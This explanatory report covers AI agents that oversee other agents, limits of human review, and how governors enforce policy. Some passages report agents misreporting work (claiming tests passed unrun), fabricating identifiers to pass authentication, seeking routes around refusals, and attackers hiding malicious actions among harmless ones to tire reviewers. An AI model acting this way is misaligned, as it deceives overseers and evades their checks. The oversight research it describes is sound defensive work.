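# Governor and auditor agents: AI systems that oversee other AI agents in real time

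## What are governor agents and auditor agents?

Governor agents and auditor agents are AI systems that oversee other AI systems while those systems are at work. A governor agent can allow, hold, block or reverse what another agent does. An auditor agent reads the record of what other agents did and reports suspected problems to a person or a governor agent, but it cannot intervene itself. Companies and researchers propose using both where many agents, often from different makers, interact faster than people can follow.

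### Agents, tool calls and principals

An AI agent is a system that plans, acts through tools and observes the results, in a loop until the task is finished or something stops it. A language model usually does the planning. The World Economic Forum's *From chatbots to personal assistants* (2026) contrasts agents with models that only generate responses. For example, a chatbot asked about a lost parcel gives advice, while an agent with the right access can look the parcel up, file the claim and refund the customer.

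The language model inside an agent only produces text. To act, it writes a tool call, a structured request that names a function and its parameters, such as "issue refund" with an order number and an amount of $140. Ordinary software then carries out the request. To prevent an action, a governor has to intervene after the model writes the tool call and before the software executes it. Gourab Basu, head of engineering at the software vendor meshIQ, describes a simple case in Help Net Security's *What happens when AI agent governance is missing at scale* (2026). Refunds under $100 go through automatically, and larger ones wait until a person confirms them. If that rule is only in the agent's prompt, the agent may fail to follow it. If separate software inspects each tool call before the refund executes, the $140 refund waits even when the agent has ignored its prompt.

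*Proof-Carrying Agent Actions* (2026) lists several forms an agent's action can take: tool calls, steps in a managed workflow, operations in a web browser, signed requests and payment intents from a digital wallet. An overseer of agents from several makers has to recognise a purchase in any of these forms.

An agent's principal is the person or organisation it acts for. The harm an agent can do to its principal depends largely on its authority, meaning the permissions it holds. In the World Economic Forum's *AI Agents in Action* (2026), a playbook for companies that adopt agents, authority ranges from reading data to making binding commitments in the organisation's name. An agent may also depart from what its principal wants. The design in *Behavioral Governance for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) treats the agent as untrusted because a jailbreak (an input crafted to make a model drop its rules)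 can turn the agent's reasoning away from the owner's intent.

Two or more agents form a multi-agent system when the actions or messages of one affect another, even if they have different owners. Agents hand tasks to one another, take results back and work in shared files. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (2026) therefore concludes that an overseer that follows one agent at a time will miss problems visible only across several agents' paths. Heterogeneous agents differ in maker, model, owner or goal. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Establishing Foundational Principles and Thresholds for Multi-Agent AI Governance*, a memo from a 2026 workshop, covers heterogeneous agents that different actors develop and operate.

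### A retailer, a supplier and a carrier

Suppose a retailer uses a buying agent to keep its shelves stocked with kettles. A supplier uses a selling agent to quote prices and accept orders, and a carrier uses a booking agent to fill its trucks. A different maker built each agent, and the agents' principals want different things. The retailer wants to pay little for the kettles, the supplier wants to charge a lot, and the carrier mostly wants full trucks.

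On an ordinary day, the stock of kettles runs low and the buying agent asks the selling agent for a quote on 400. The selling agent names a price, and the buying agent places the order. The selling agent confirms it and asks the booking agent for space on a truck. No one at the three companies watches these exchanges as they happen.

This system can also have two overseers, a governor and an auditor. Every order passes through the governor before it reaches the supplier. The governor can let the order go, hold it for a person or refuse it, and it can cancel a sent order for as long as the supplier accepts cancellations. The auditor reads the order book, which is the running record of quotes, orders, confirmations and bookings, but it cannot change or stop an order. Suppose the booking agent replies "no truck available", and the buying agent misreads this as a failed purchase and orders the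 400 kettles again, four times in an hour. Each order looks normal on its own, so a governor that checks orders one by one may pass them all. The auditor reads the whole book, so it has a fair chance of noticing the repeated orders.

### Power and timing

What separates the two roles is power. An auditor's report can lead to a block, but something or someone else does the blocking.

Timing also separates the two roles, though less cleanly. A governor can veto an action before it takes effect or halt a sequence of actions partway through. It can also act afterwards, by rolling the system back to an earlier state or by taking a compensating action, such as refunding a payment. *Harnessing Embodied Agents* (2026), a paper on agents that act in the physical world, combines these functions in one software layer that checks policies, interrupts on anomalies, starts a rollback or recovery, and takes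 in human approvals. An auditor works during the action or soon after it, and even if it reads each message as soon as it appears, the recipient may well have read the message too.

In *Sentinel Agents for Secure and Trustworthy Agentic AI in Multi-Agent Systems*, Gosmar and Dahl (2025) explain that the choice between the roles is partly a choice of where to put the overseer. They compare several positions, including a proxy and a continuous listener. A proxy receives every message before it enters the shared conversation, so it can block messages, but it slows the traffic and can become a single point of failure. A continuous listener subscribes to the traffic without intercepting it. It adds no delay and has the broadest view of the system, which suits it to spotting collusion, but it cannot stop a message before delivery. When their prototype ran on a single laptop, rule-based checks took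 well under a millisecond per message, while inspection by a local language model took several seconds. Slow inspection is a bigger problem for a proxy, because every message has to wait for it.

"Real time" therefore means fast enough to change the outcome. In September 2025, Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents* defined real-time failure detection as automated monitoring that tracks an agent's behaviour as it unfolds, flags anomalies, and then either halts the agent or hands the matter to a person. The time limit depends on how soon the action becomes hard to undo, and Partnership on AI counts payments, deleted data and sent messages among irreversible actions. For the kettles, a veto has to come before the order leaves the retailer. A cancellation might still work an hour later if the truck is not yet loaded. An audit finding next month would be too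 late to affect this order, but it may prevent another bad one.

Some serious auditing happens after the fact rather than in real time. After a swarm of AI agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026, the evaluation organisation METR investigated what the agents had done. Hall and Thompson (2026) write in *How reliably can AI audit AI?* that METR's team had about 1,300 transcripts to examine, many of them millions of tokens long (a token is a word or piece of a word), and spent roughly $400,000 on AI models to help read them. The investigation produced a thorough public report, but it could not have stopped the attack because the attack was long over.

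### The Forum's white paper of 2025

The World Economic Forum uses the words "governor" and "auditor" together in *AI Agents in Action*, a November 2025 white paper written with the consultancy Capgemini. In the last chapter, on future ecosystems of agents that trade and negotiate across company boundaries, the Forum predicts that dedicated agents "will monitor, audit or regulate the actions of other agents". They would validate transactions, detect anomalies and correct unsafe or unintended behaviour. The Forum expects them to help oversight keep pace as agents multiply, but warns against relying too heavily on agents to supervise other agents.

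The white paper runs to more than thirty pages but covers the idea only in those two sentences, with no design or test. The Forum does not specify which of the two names goes with which task. The long list of contributors from large technology companies and universities suggests that the idea has some currency among people who build agents, but it is weak evidence that such overseers work. The World Economic Forum itself describes the wide deployment of multi-agent ecosystems as being in its early stages. The white paper is more concrete about the failures that make overseers attractive. Two agents may interpret the same instruction differently and then act against each other or duplicate work, and a fault in one tightly linked system may spread to the rest.

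The terms are still used loosely. In a companion article for the Forum, *How to build a strong foundation for AI agent evaluation and governance*, Larsen describes "auditor agents" that help to monitor, validate and regulate, though regulating is a governor's power. Larsen also repeats the warning, describing dependence on agents that monitor other agents as a new vulnerability.

### Earlier proposals and rival names

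The idea predates language-model agents. In *Designing AI Systems that Obey Our Laws and Values* (2016), Amitai Etzioni and Oren Etzioni called for "AI Guardians", a second layer of AI systems that would check whether working systems had strayed from their programmers' guidelines and bring them back if so. They argued that people could not do this unaided because the working systems are opaque, make more and more choices without asking anyone, and keep learning after launch, so their behaviour drifts in ways no human can follow in real time.

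The Etzionis sorted their guardians by job. An interrogator would find out why a fleet of drones kept crashing, and an auditor would examine the treatment recommendations that software makes in intensive care. A monitor would watch a self-driving car to make sure it did not learn to speed from the human drivers around it. Only the enforcer clearly had the power to act. If a military contractor suffered repeated hacks and ignored the warnings, the enforcer could alert the contractor's clients or suspend its security clearance.

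The Etzionis also rejected the objection that an overseer would have to be cleverer than what it oversees. They compared it to a household circuit breaker, which is reliable even though it is far simpler than the wiring and appliances it protects. In their view, the overseer needs only enough ability to avoid being outwitted. The comparison is fair for harms that show up in one measurable quantity, as an overload shows up in the current. It helps less with the repeated kettle orders, where the fault lies in what the messages mean. Their examples also mostly pair one overseer with one system or organisation, and they hardly discuss many agents acting on each other. In their scheme, people keep final authority, and every system, including the guardians, has an off switch.

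Researchers on electronic institutions, which are rule-bound marketplaces for software agents, used the word "governor" for a component that stood between each agent and the shared rules. *3 Ways to Responsibly Manage Multi-Agent Systems*, from the business-software company Salesforce, uses the word in a sense closer to the present one. In a workflow with customer service agents and finance agents, a higher-level "governor" agent could manage and monitor the whole process and identify where someone or something needs to intervene. Salesforce offers this as a possibility and reports no results. Its governor also has an easier task than one between the retailer and the supplier, because a single company sets the objectives for all the agents it oversees.

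Market analysts prefer the term "guardian agent". Gartner (2025), a research firm that advises companies on technology, uses it for reviewers, monitors and protectors alike. It predicts that guardian agents will make up at least 10 to 15 percent of the market for AI agents by 2030. Because there are so many labels, it is safer to judge a product by what it can do than by its name.

| Name | Where it comes from | What it does | Role |
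|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer | Gartner | Checks AI output for accuracy and acceptable use | Auditor, of content more than of actions |
| Monitor | Gartner | Tracks agents' actions so that a person or an AI can follow up | Auditor |
| Protector | Gartner | Adjusts or blocks actions and permissions | Governor |
| Sentinel | Gosmar and Dahl | Inspects messages between agents | Auditor as a listener, governor as a proxy |
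| Coordinator | Gosmar and Dahl | Receives the sentinels' alerts and can quarantine an agent | Governor |
| Watchdog | Salesforce | Looks for unusual patterns and passes them to people | Auditor |

Some coding products add an approval agent, which clears or refuses the commands of a coding agent and so belongs with the governors.

### Audits before release

"Auditing" can also mean testing a model before release. Developers use AI agents to probe a new model for hidden flaws or dangerous abilities, and use the findings to help decide whether to release it. In this report, an auditor agent examines the live conduct of agents after deployment, when they are handling real orders and dealing with other people's agents. The World Economic Forum's list of baseline safeguards separates the two, with sandbox trials and third-party audits under testing, and logs and anomaly alerts under monitoring.

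Testing before release cannot replace live oversight, because much of what an agent will do depends on which other agents it meets. An agent might fetch outside data, write a script to process it and pass the result to another agent. According to *Runtime Governance for AI Agents*, nobody could have specified the consequences of that path at design time. The retailer may test its buying agent for months against the supplier's selling agent, but if the supplier then switches its agent to a new model overnight, the test results describe an agent that is no longer in use.

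## Why can people alone not supervise many agents at once?

A person can supervise a few agents by reading each action before it takes effect. With hundreds of agents, there are too many actions to read, the agents respond to one another before anyone has finished reading, and the records are hard to understand even with plenty of time. Hiring more reviewers helps mainly with the number of actions. Each person still reads at the same speed, and may understand less if they see only part of what happened.

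### The arithmetic of reviewing every action

Suppose the retailer in the kettle example grows to 200 agents. Each takes 30 actions an hour that someone should review, and each review takes 30 seconds. That makes 6,000 reviews an hour, or 50 hours of work, so the retailer needs 50 people reviewing at all times.

Fifty reviewers is an optimistic estimate because it assumes that nobody ever pauses. *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (Cummings and Mitchell, 2008), a paper on drone operators, cites several studies in which performance fell significantly once operators were busy more than 70 percent of the time. Keeping reviewers below that level raises the number needed at any one time from 50 to 72. Agents also work at night and on weekends. A week has 168 hours and a full-time employee covers about 40 of them, so keeping 72 desks occupied takes roughly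 300 employees, which is more than the number of agents the retailer runs.

Robotics researchers met the same problem more than twenty years ago. In 2003, Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, introduced a measure called fan-out, the number of robots that one person can run effectively. Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues (2005), in *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments*, explain how to calculate it:

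agents per operator = unattended time / attention time + 1

Unattended time is how long a robot can run alone before its performance drops below a chosen threshold. Attention time is how long the operator needs to restore its performance. An operator who can attend to three other robots while the first runs alone can handle four in total, which is why the formula adds 1. Each of the retailer's agents needs a 30-second review every two minutes, so it runs unattended for 90 seconds. The formula gives 90/30 + 1 = 4 agents per reviewer, so 200 agents again need 50 reviewers.

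Engineers still use this measure for planning. *FleetScape* (2026), for example, uses a version of it to size drone fleets. In practice, one operator can handle only a small number of machines. Cummings and Mitchell cite simulations in which one operator handled between 1 and 12 aircraft, and *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023) cites earlier work that puts the number at 8 to 12 robots.

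The basic formula overestimates capacity because it leaves out waiting time. Two drones may need help at the same moment, or the operator may not notice that a drone needs help. Cummings and Mitchell added waiting time to attention time in the formula and tested the result on a simulation in which each operator supervised four drones. The predicted capacity fell by up to 67 percent, mainly because operators lost track of the situation. It still fell by 36 percent in a highly automated version where operators stepped in only for exceptions. If the retailer's agents wait 30 seconds on average for a reviewer, each reviewer can supervise 90/(30 + 30) + 1 = 2.5 agents, and the retailer needs 80 reviewers. In *Fan-Out Revisited*, Perkins, Johnson and colleagues (2025) propose a model that they describe as more accurate than the usual ones.

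The best agents now finish tasks that take a skilled person many hours, but Zhu and Cai (2026), in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, warn against entering a very large number for unattended time on that basis. The "time horizon" in such results is the length of task, in human working time, that a system completes half the time. It measures how hard the tasks are. An agent with an eight-hour time horizon fails at half of its eight-hour tasks, and it may go wrong in the first minute.

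The formula also assumes that one robot's performance does not depend on another's. Agents that trade or share files break this assumption, so a reviewer must also consider pairs of agents. Each of n agents can deal with n − 1 others, and this counts every pair twice, so there are n(n − 1)/2 possible pairs. The three kettle agents make 3 pairs, 20 agents make 190, and 200 agents make 19,900. Spending one minute a day on each of those 19,900 pairs would take about 332 hours of work daily.

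The 19,900 links are an upper bound, because most agents will never deal with most others, and a designer can cut the number to 199 by routing all traffic through one central agent. But the count leaves out problems that only arise among three or more agents, such as the repeated kettle orders.

### Speed and legibility

More staff would not solve the speed problem. Ten people reading the same message still need 30 seconds, and agents that exchange one message a second will have sent 30 more by then. In August 2026 the Gradient Institute, an Australian research organisation, published a study it had prepared for the Australian government. The study, *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), counts speed among the new problems because a failure can cascade through a system before a person can intervene.

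If a governor holds each action until someone has read it, the speed problem becomes a delay. A task with 40 held steps waits at least 20 minutes, even if a reviewer is free at every step. That delay is acceptable for the kettles, but not for a price quote that expires in ten seconds.

Even when agents act slowly and rarely, their actions can be impossible for a person to judge. Reid and colleagues use the term "oversight illegibility" for cases where the planning behind a decision is spread across several agents, so no single log contains all of it. To explain the repeated kettle orders, a reviewer would have to read the booking agent's log alongside the buying agent's. A model's written reasoning can help, though Reid and colleagues caution that it does not always match the strategy the model follows.

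Most people do not read an agent's logs, only the summary it writes at the end. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, compared these summaries with the recorded actions in 5,851 real coding sessions. The median session had 59 actions, and the median summary made four claims. On average, a summary referred to about one action in eleven, and a language model that saw only the summary could reconstruct roughly a fifth of the log. Some summaries also made claims that the log did not support. One stated that all tests had passed in a session where the agent never ran the tests. The collection covers only coding, and one product accounts for 83 percent of the sessions, so agents in other fields may report better or worse.

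Approval prompts can be just as opaque. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents mishandling files and finds that user review contributed to the problem in 105 of them. In 80 reports the user had switched on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative. For example, a prompt to run "setup.py" looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code the script contains.

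### Automation bias, vigilance and approval fatigue

The staffing figures above assume that every 30-second review is a real check. Decades of research on automation give reasons to doubt this. People tend to accept a machine's suggestion even when it is wrong, which is called automation bias. Their vigilance, or sustained attention to rare events, fades when almost nothing goes wrong. After many requests, they also develop approval fatigue and keep clicking "approve" without reading.

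Lisanne Bainbridge's classic 1983 paper, "Ironies of automation", points out that an operator who hands routine work to a machine loses the practice and awareness needed to take over when the machine fails. Reid and colleagues also draw on Parasuraman and Riley's 1997 paper, *Humans and Automation*, to explain how reviewers come to over-trust automated output and stop maintaining their own understanding of the task. Cummings and Mitchell note that operators lose awareness when they have too much to do, but also when they have too little and become bored and complacent, so a lighter workload does not always solve the problem.

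The same weakness appears when one person oversees one agent. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people completed programming tasks with a coding agent. The agent sometimes produced correct code, sometimes code with a defect that failed the automatic checks, and sometimes code with a silent defect that passed them. Participants readily spotted the visible failures, but they often missed the silent defects while feeling highly confident. Some found evidence of a defect and misread it. So people can still investigate well when something prompts them to, but a plausible result doesn't prompt them to investigate.

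*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that the problem gets worse with time. This position paper reviews earlier research and reports no new experiment. Its central claim is that "oversight degrades the overseer". Routine approvals push people towards quick, habitual judgement. Because the agent does the work, its overseers lose the skill to evaluate it. If developers treat approvals as a sign of success and train on them, later agents may learn to produce confident, skimmable plans that tired people approve without careful checking.

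The evidence for these steps is uneven. Research on older kinds of automation provides fairly good evidence that people lose skills. For language models, the paper relies more on self-reports and early findings, such as a study that found reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with AI. The training loop is plausible but hypothetical.

Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, puts numbers on a related idea, that asking a person about more actions can make a system less safe. Turan labelled 125 actions of coding agents as safe, needing approval or forbidden, deliberately including many hard cases. A language model scored most of them for risk, and simple rules handled the clear ones. Turan then simulated a tiring reviewer who catches a dangerous action with probability

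r = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C))

where ℓ is the number of reviews so far and C is the reviewer's capacity. With a capacity of 25, the simulated reviewer is perfect up to the 25th review, catches 90 percent at the 30th, and falls to 20 percent from the 65th on.

At that capacity, sending every action to the reviewer let 57 percent of the dangerous ones through. The best result came from sending 64 percent of actions, which let 42 percent of the dangerous ones through. Escalating fewer let more dangerous actions past the automated guard, and escalating more wore out the reviewer. An attacker can exploit this fatigue by burying one malicious action among harmless ones. When the guard escalated 88 percent of routine actions, 50 harmless fillers gave the attack a 40 percent chance of success. When it escalated 26 percent, the attack's chance stayed at zero until there were about 100 fillers.

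Turan acknowledges that the peak follows from the assumed fatigue curve and that nobody has fitted the curve to real people. The study's other finding also lacks human data. Three language models, playing a cautious, a pragmatic and a compliance-minded reviewer, agreed only moderately on which actions were safe (a kappa of 0.52, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). The cautious one called 45 of the 125 actions safe and the pragmatic one 87. Human reviewers may well differ in the same way, in which case a bigger review team would also be less consistent.

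### Anthropic's comparison of people and a classifier

In August 2026, Anthropic announced that "auto mode" would become the default on the individual and team plans of its coding agent, Claude Code. In this mode, a classifier automatically checks each tool call, replacing the approval prompts. The announcement, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), includes a controlled comparison between the classifier and human reviewers. Anthropic was testing its own product and had a commercial interest in the result.

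Anthropic hired 1,053 paid professional testers through a research firm. The testers did coding work in an environment built for the study, away from their own projects. They knew someone was evaluating them, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the firm replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. The command did not run even if the tester approved it.

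The testers caught the dangerous command 143 times out of 1,053, or 13.6 percent. The classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89 percent, including 800 that a person had approved. People stopped only 6 of the 116 commands that the classifier allowed, and both missed the other 110. Having people review every command as well would therefore have raised the total caught from 89.0 to 89.6 percent.

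The testers' catch rate also fell from about 17 percent early in a session to about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. This decline fits approval fatigue, but fatigue explains only a small part of the failure, because testers who had seen few prompts still missed about five dangerous commands in six. Turan's simulated reviewer starts out perfect, which is far too optimistic given these results.

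The 13.6 percent may not apply to other workplaces. The testers had no code of their own to lose and may have clicked faster than they would at work. Each faced one dangerous command, of a kind that Anthropic calls clear. Anthropic gives no false-alarm rate for this comparison, and a classifier that blocked everything would have scored 100 percent. The gap is so wide that an independent test would probably find one in the same direction, but it could easily be smaller.

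Anthropic's usage data are harder to interpret. Users approve 97 percent of permission prompts, but a careful reviewer would also approve most of them because they concern harmless commands. The same users reject 39 percent of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval. This shows that they engage more with plans, but they may reject a plan because it is clumsy or not what they wanted, so the figure doesn't measure how many dangerous plans they catch. Many users have stopped reviewing commands one by one. About 62 percent have at some point bypassed permissions or told the program not to ask again about shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with permission checks off.

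Data from real work are consistent with the experiment. Among sessions from May and June 2026 that Anthropic's safety systems had already flagged, 6.3 percent of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4 percent of those in auto mode. An AI model graded the sessions. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

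*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, suggests that people may habitually approve everything because they are tired or under pressure to deliver. A company should therefore be slow to take repeated approval as a sign of growing trust in the agent.

Reid and colleagues call the underlying condition "oversight saturation". Agents produce more than their reviewers can scrutinise, and the reviewers keep approving the work without checking it. The researchers stress that saturation can go unnoticed long before a specific failure slips through. An organisation can therefore have a person at every approval step, as some laws on human oversight seem to encourage, and still have very little oversight.

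### Could better design rescue human review?

A good objection to much of this evidence is that it shows people failing at a badly designed job, in which they answer endless prompts about commands whose effects they cannot see. Perhaps the answer is to redesign the job, slow the agents down or give them fewer powers. Mitchell and colleagues roughly agree. They want human overseers' needs to count as much as agents' abilities, and propose breaks, rotation between tasks, practice without AI, and interfaces that make the reviewer think before approving.

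Some evidence suggests that people can adapt how they supervise agents. Dissanayake and colleagues found that visible failures restored people's scrutiny. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites Anthropic's finding that experienced users approve more actions automatically but also interrupt their agents more often. These users seem to have shifted their attention to when it is useful.

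The table applies four methods to the retailer's 200 agents and 6,000 hourly actions to estimate how much redesign would save. The review times are illustrative, and the fourth row uses a share from Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich's coding sessions.

| What people review | Reviews per hour | Time per review | Reviewers needed at all times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every action | 6,000 | 30 seconds | 50 |
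| Batches of ten actions | 600 | 1 minute | 10 |
| One plan per agent per hour | 200 | 2 minutes | 7 |
| Only commands that match a list of irreversible ones (0.3 percent) | about 19 | 5 minutes | 2 |

The table has no row for better interfaces because they mainly shorten each review. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), 12 participants found errors in an agent's trace faster with a redesigned display. According to Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich's account of that work, the display raised participants' confidence more than their accuracy, which is worrying in a reviewer. Even if a better display halved the review time, the retailer would still need 25 reviewers, and it would need 50 again once it had 400 agents.

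Batching saves more and can also improve legibility, since four identical kettle orders are much easier to notice on one screen than in separate prompts spread over an hour. Robot operators get a similar gain when they give one command to a group of robots. But either the ten actions wait until the batch is complete, which slows the agent, or they take effect immediately and the reviewer can no longer veto them. The table also assumes that a person can judge ten actions in a minute.

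People seem most attentive when they review plans. But approving a plan controls what an agent does only if the agent follows it, and in the sessions that Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich could measure, agents abandoned an average of 27.7 percent of their stated steps. Leaving the plan was not in itself a bad sign, since developers were no more likely to correct the work afterwards, and an agent may drop a step for a good reason after reading the code. Still, somebody has to compare the agent's actions with the plan, and reading every action to do so brings back the original 6,000 reviews an hour.

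Sorting actions by risk reduces reviewers' work the most. Of the 355,942 actions in the same coding sessions, only 1,148 matched a list of irreversible commands, such as recursive deletions. That list is narrow and omits payments and emails, and a trading agent would have a much larger share of actions that nobody can undo. Software must also sort all 6,000 actions before a person looks at any, so reviewers will never see a harmful action that the software labels low-risk.

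Slowing the agents also works, but they get less done. Five reviewers can cover 200 agents if each agent takes three reviewable actions an hour instead of thirty. Reid and colleagues recommend a milder version, in which the organisation sets a maximum load per reviewer and slows or pauses low-priority agents when the queue exceeds it. A company can do this only with its own agents, so the retailer cannot slow the supplier's.

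Of all these measures, limiting agents' powers probably gives the most protection for the least effort. If the buying agent can order at most 400 kettles a day, the repeated orders fail without anyone having to notice them. But limits don't prevent every problem. Practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* described agents that did more than they were asked to do while staying inside the permitted workspace, and agents tend to look for another route after a refusal. Software also has to enforce the limit on every order.

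With these measures in place, the retailer's few remaining reviewers would see only difficult cases and could grow inattentive in the quiet hours between them. Both Reid and colleagues and Mitchell and colleagues recommend planting known errors among the real cases to measure how many the reviewers catch. If a reviewer starts to miss them, the retailer can reduce that person's load or move them to other work before a real error comes up. Reid and colleagues would also leave some ordinary decisions to people to keep them in practice.

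## How does a governor decide whether an action may go ahead?

A governor checks each action an agent proposes against a policy and returns a verdict before the action takes effect. Some checks are mechanical, such as comparing an amount with a limit. Others need judgement, usually from a language model. That judgement is sometimes wrong, so the governor has to weigh the harm an action might do against the useful work that could be lost by blocking it.

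### One order, step by step

Suppose the buying agent in the kettle example is trying to order 400 kettles at $20 each. Its language model writes a tool call specifying the supplier, quantity and price. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (Guo, Hao and colleagues, 2026) calls the software around an agent's model the harness. Its parts include an action interface, which runs tool calls, and a layer for verification and governance. The governor belongs in that layer, and the harness must pass the order to the governor before the action interface sends anything to the supplier.

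The governor then translates the order into a standard description, which *Proof-Carrying Agent Actions* calls an action envelope, so that the same rules work whatever form the order takes. The envelope names the agent, the organisation behind it and the systems it may use. It also describes the boundary the action crosses: who owns the destination, whether the agent is using a company or a personal account, and whether anyone can reverse the result. For the kettles, the envelope would show an $8,000 purchase from an outside supplier through the retailer's own account, which the retailer can cancel until the carrier loads the truck.

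The governor next checks whether the request really comes from the buying agent and whether that agent may buy from this supplier. It should rely on a credential that the model cannot write itself. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of ways to specify and enforce safe behaviour, describes a model that made up user identifiers to get past authentication checks.

A governor can decide by applying fixed rules. *Soteria* (2026) attaches a contract to every tool, with a precondition on the inputs and a postcondition on both the inputs and the outputs. For the order tool, the precondition might require a price within 10 percent of the last quote, and the postcondition might require the supplier's confirmation to show the quantity ordered. The governor can use only the precondition to block an order, because the confirmation arrives after the order has been sent.

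If the rules leave doubt, a language model reads the order alongside recent messages and stock figures, which may show that 400 kettles are already on their way. The governor turns the model's judgement into a verdict and can give a reason if it refuses. The gates tested in *Reason Less, Verify More* (Reddy, Challaram and Basu, 2026) send the agent this reason in place of the tool's normal result, so that the agent can plan again.

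Finally, the governor records the order, the verdict and the outcome. *Proof-Carrying Agent Actions* also records what the agent assumed, and keeps evidence for both refused and completed actions. For the repeated kettle order, the record would show that the agent assumed the earlier purchase had failed, which anyone could check against the order book.

### Closing the ways around the governor

None of this helps if the agent can place an order without going through the governor. Schneider (2000) notes in *Enforceable Security Policies* that a rule against sending messages after reading a file works only if its definition of "send" covers every way to send a message, including obscure ones. Similarly, if the buying agent has a web browser and the supplier's site has an order form, a governor attached only to the order tool will miss orders placed through the form. One remedy is to keep the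 supplier's password from the agent and let only the governor's software use it.

Security engineers call this requirement complete mediation. Schneider adds that the monitor must be able to stop the program, and that the program must be unable to alter the monitor. An agent with permission to edit files should therefore not have write access to the governor's rules or running totals.

How much a governor can control depends on the product that runs the agent. *Proof-Carrying Agent Actions* rates interception as strong when the governor's code sits inside the agent's software or when that software pauses for the governor before each tool call. It rates a gateway between the agent and an outside service as moderate, and an observer that receives reports afterwards as weak. A company that buys a hosted agent expecting to govern its actions may only be able to audit them.

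### Six verdicts and how they performed

A governor can do more than allow or block an action. *Proof-Carrying Agent Actions* lists six possible verdicts, and the table applies them to the kettles.

| Verdict | When the governor might give it |
|---|---|
| Allow | The order matches stock needs and the usual price |
| Ask for evidence | The agent reports a failed purchase, so the governor requests the supplier's order status |
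| Hold for approval | The order exceeds the amount the agent may spend alone |
| Deny | The supplier is on a blocked list |
| Defer | The order status is unavailable, so the governor cannot yet tell |
| Observe only | A hosted platform has already placed the order and reports it afterwards |

"Observe only" mainly means that the governor had no chance to stop the order, rather than being a judgement about the order itself. The design labels approvals in a similar way, so a later reader can tell whether an approval actually held the action back or was only logged.

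The method has five checkpoints. The governor first decides whether the action is admissible, then opens a record called a certificate, notes the agent's assumptions, waits for any approval and adds the outcome. The certificate has the same form whichever company's software runs the agent, so a retailer can compare a purchase by a coding tool with one by a hosted shopping agent.

Zexun Wang, who wrote the paper, tested the method on 24 types of action, each replayed in four kinds of agent software, making 96 cases. The method chose the expected outcome in every case. A set of static rules did so in 58.3 percent of cases, and a single risk score in 37.5 percent. The static rules caught every severe case, but only 40 percent of their blocks were correct. Without the facts about destinations and accounts, the method's accuracy fell to 87.5 percent, and it sent fewer actions to people for approval.

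The perfect score is weak evidence because Wang built the benchmark alongside the system and has not published its cases, so nobody else can check whether the expected answers are sensible. The 96 cases are also only 24 situations in different wrappers, and they cover just four outcomes: allow, simulate first, require approval and block. The drop in accuracy without the boundary facts is more informative, since it suggests that a governor needs to know where an action is going as well as what kind of action it is.

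### What can a governor enforce?

Some rules are impossible for any governor to enforce, however accurate its checks. Schneider worked out the limits for a monitor that can only watch a program's steps and stop the program before a forbidden one. He described such a monitor as a security automaton, a set of states with conditions for moving between them. For the rule about files and messages, the automaton starts in a state called "no file read", which permits every step. Reading a file moves it to "file read", which has no transition for sending a message, so the monitor stops the program if it then tries to send one.

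Schneider proved that monitors of this kind can enforce only safety properties, which are rules that some bad thing never happens, such as "never buy from a blocked supplier". Any violation occurs at a definite step, and nothing that happens later can repair it. The rule "the supplier eventually delivers every paid order" is not a safety property, because the kettles may still arrive, however late they are. A governor could block the selling agent's other actions until it delivers, but it cannot make the agent deliver.

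A deadline does not always solve this. "Deliver within five days" is a safety property, but a monitor that can only stop programs cannot keep the deadline from passing. Rules against leaks are hard to enforce for a different reason. Whether the buying agent's messages reveal the retailer's maximum price depends on what it would have written if the maximum had been different, and a single run cannot show that. A monitor can instead enforce a stricter rule, such as a ban on all messages about price, but this also blocks harmless messages.

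*Edit Automata* (Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, 2003) studies more powerful monitors, which can suppress an action or insert a new one as well as stop the program. It requires an edit automaton to be sound, meaning that its output obeys the policy, and transparent, meaning that it preserves the effect of runs that already obey. In the paper's example, a customer at a market must pay for any apples taken. The automaton holds back the "take" action until a matching payment arrives, then releases both together. If the customer does something else first, the automaton issues a warning and the sale does not happen.

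In principle, this trick can enforce any property of a finite run, because the monitor can hold everything back until the whole sequence obeys the policy and then release it. But agents often need the result of one action before they can choose the next. If a governor holds the kettle order until it sees a truck booking, and the buying agent will not request a truck until the supplier confirms the order, both wait forever. Ligatti and colleagues show that when a monitor must pass on each valid action before it looks at the next, and the program may attempt any actions in any order, the extra powers add nothing and the monitor can again enforce only safety properties.

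*What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) finds a similar limit for governors of AI agents. For example, a governor cannot enforce the rule that a confirmation must eventually follow every payment. If it allows an irreversible payment, the confirmation may never come, and if it refuses, it also stops agents that would have confirmed. Letting the governor substitute a different action does not solve the problem. The retailer can get much of what it wants from a safety property, such as "no new payment while an earlier one is unconfirmed", which limits the damage to one payment.

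### Spending caps need memory

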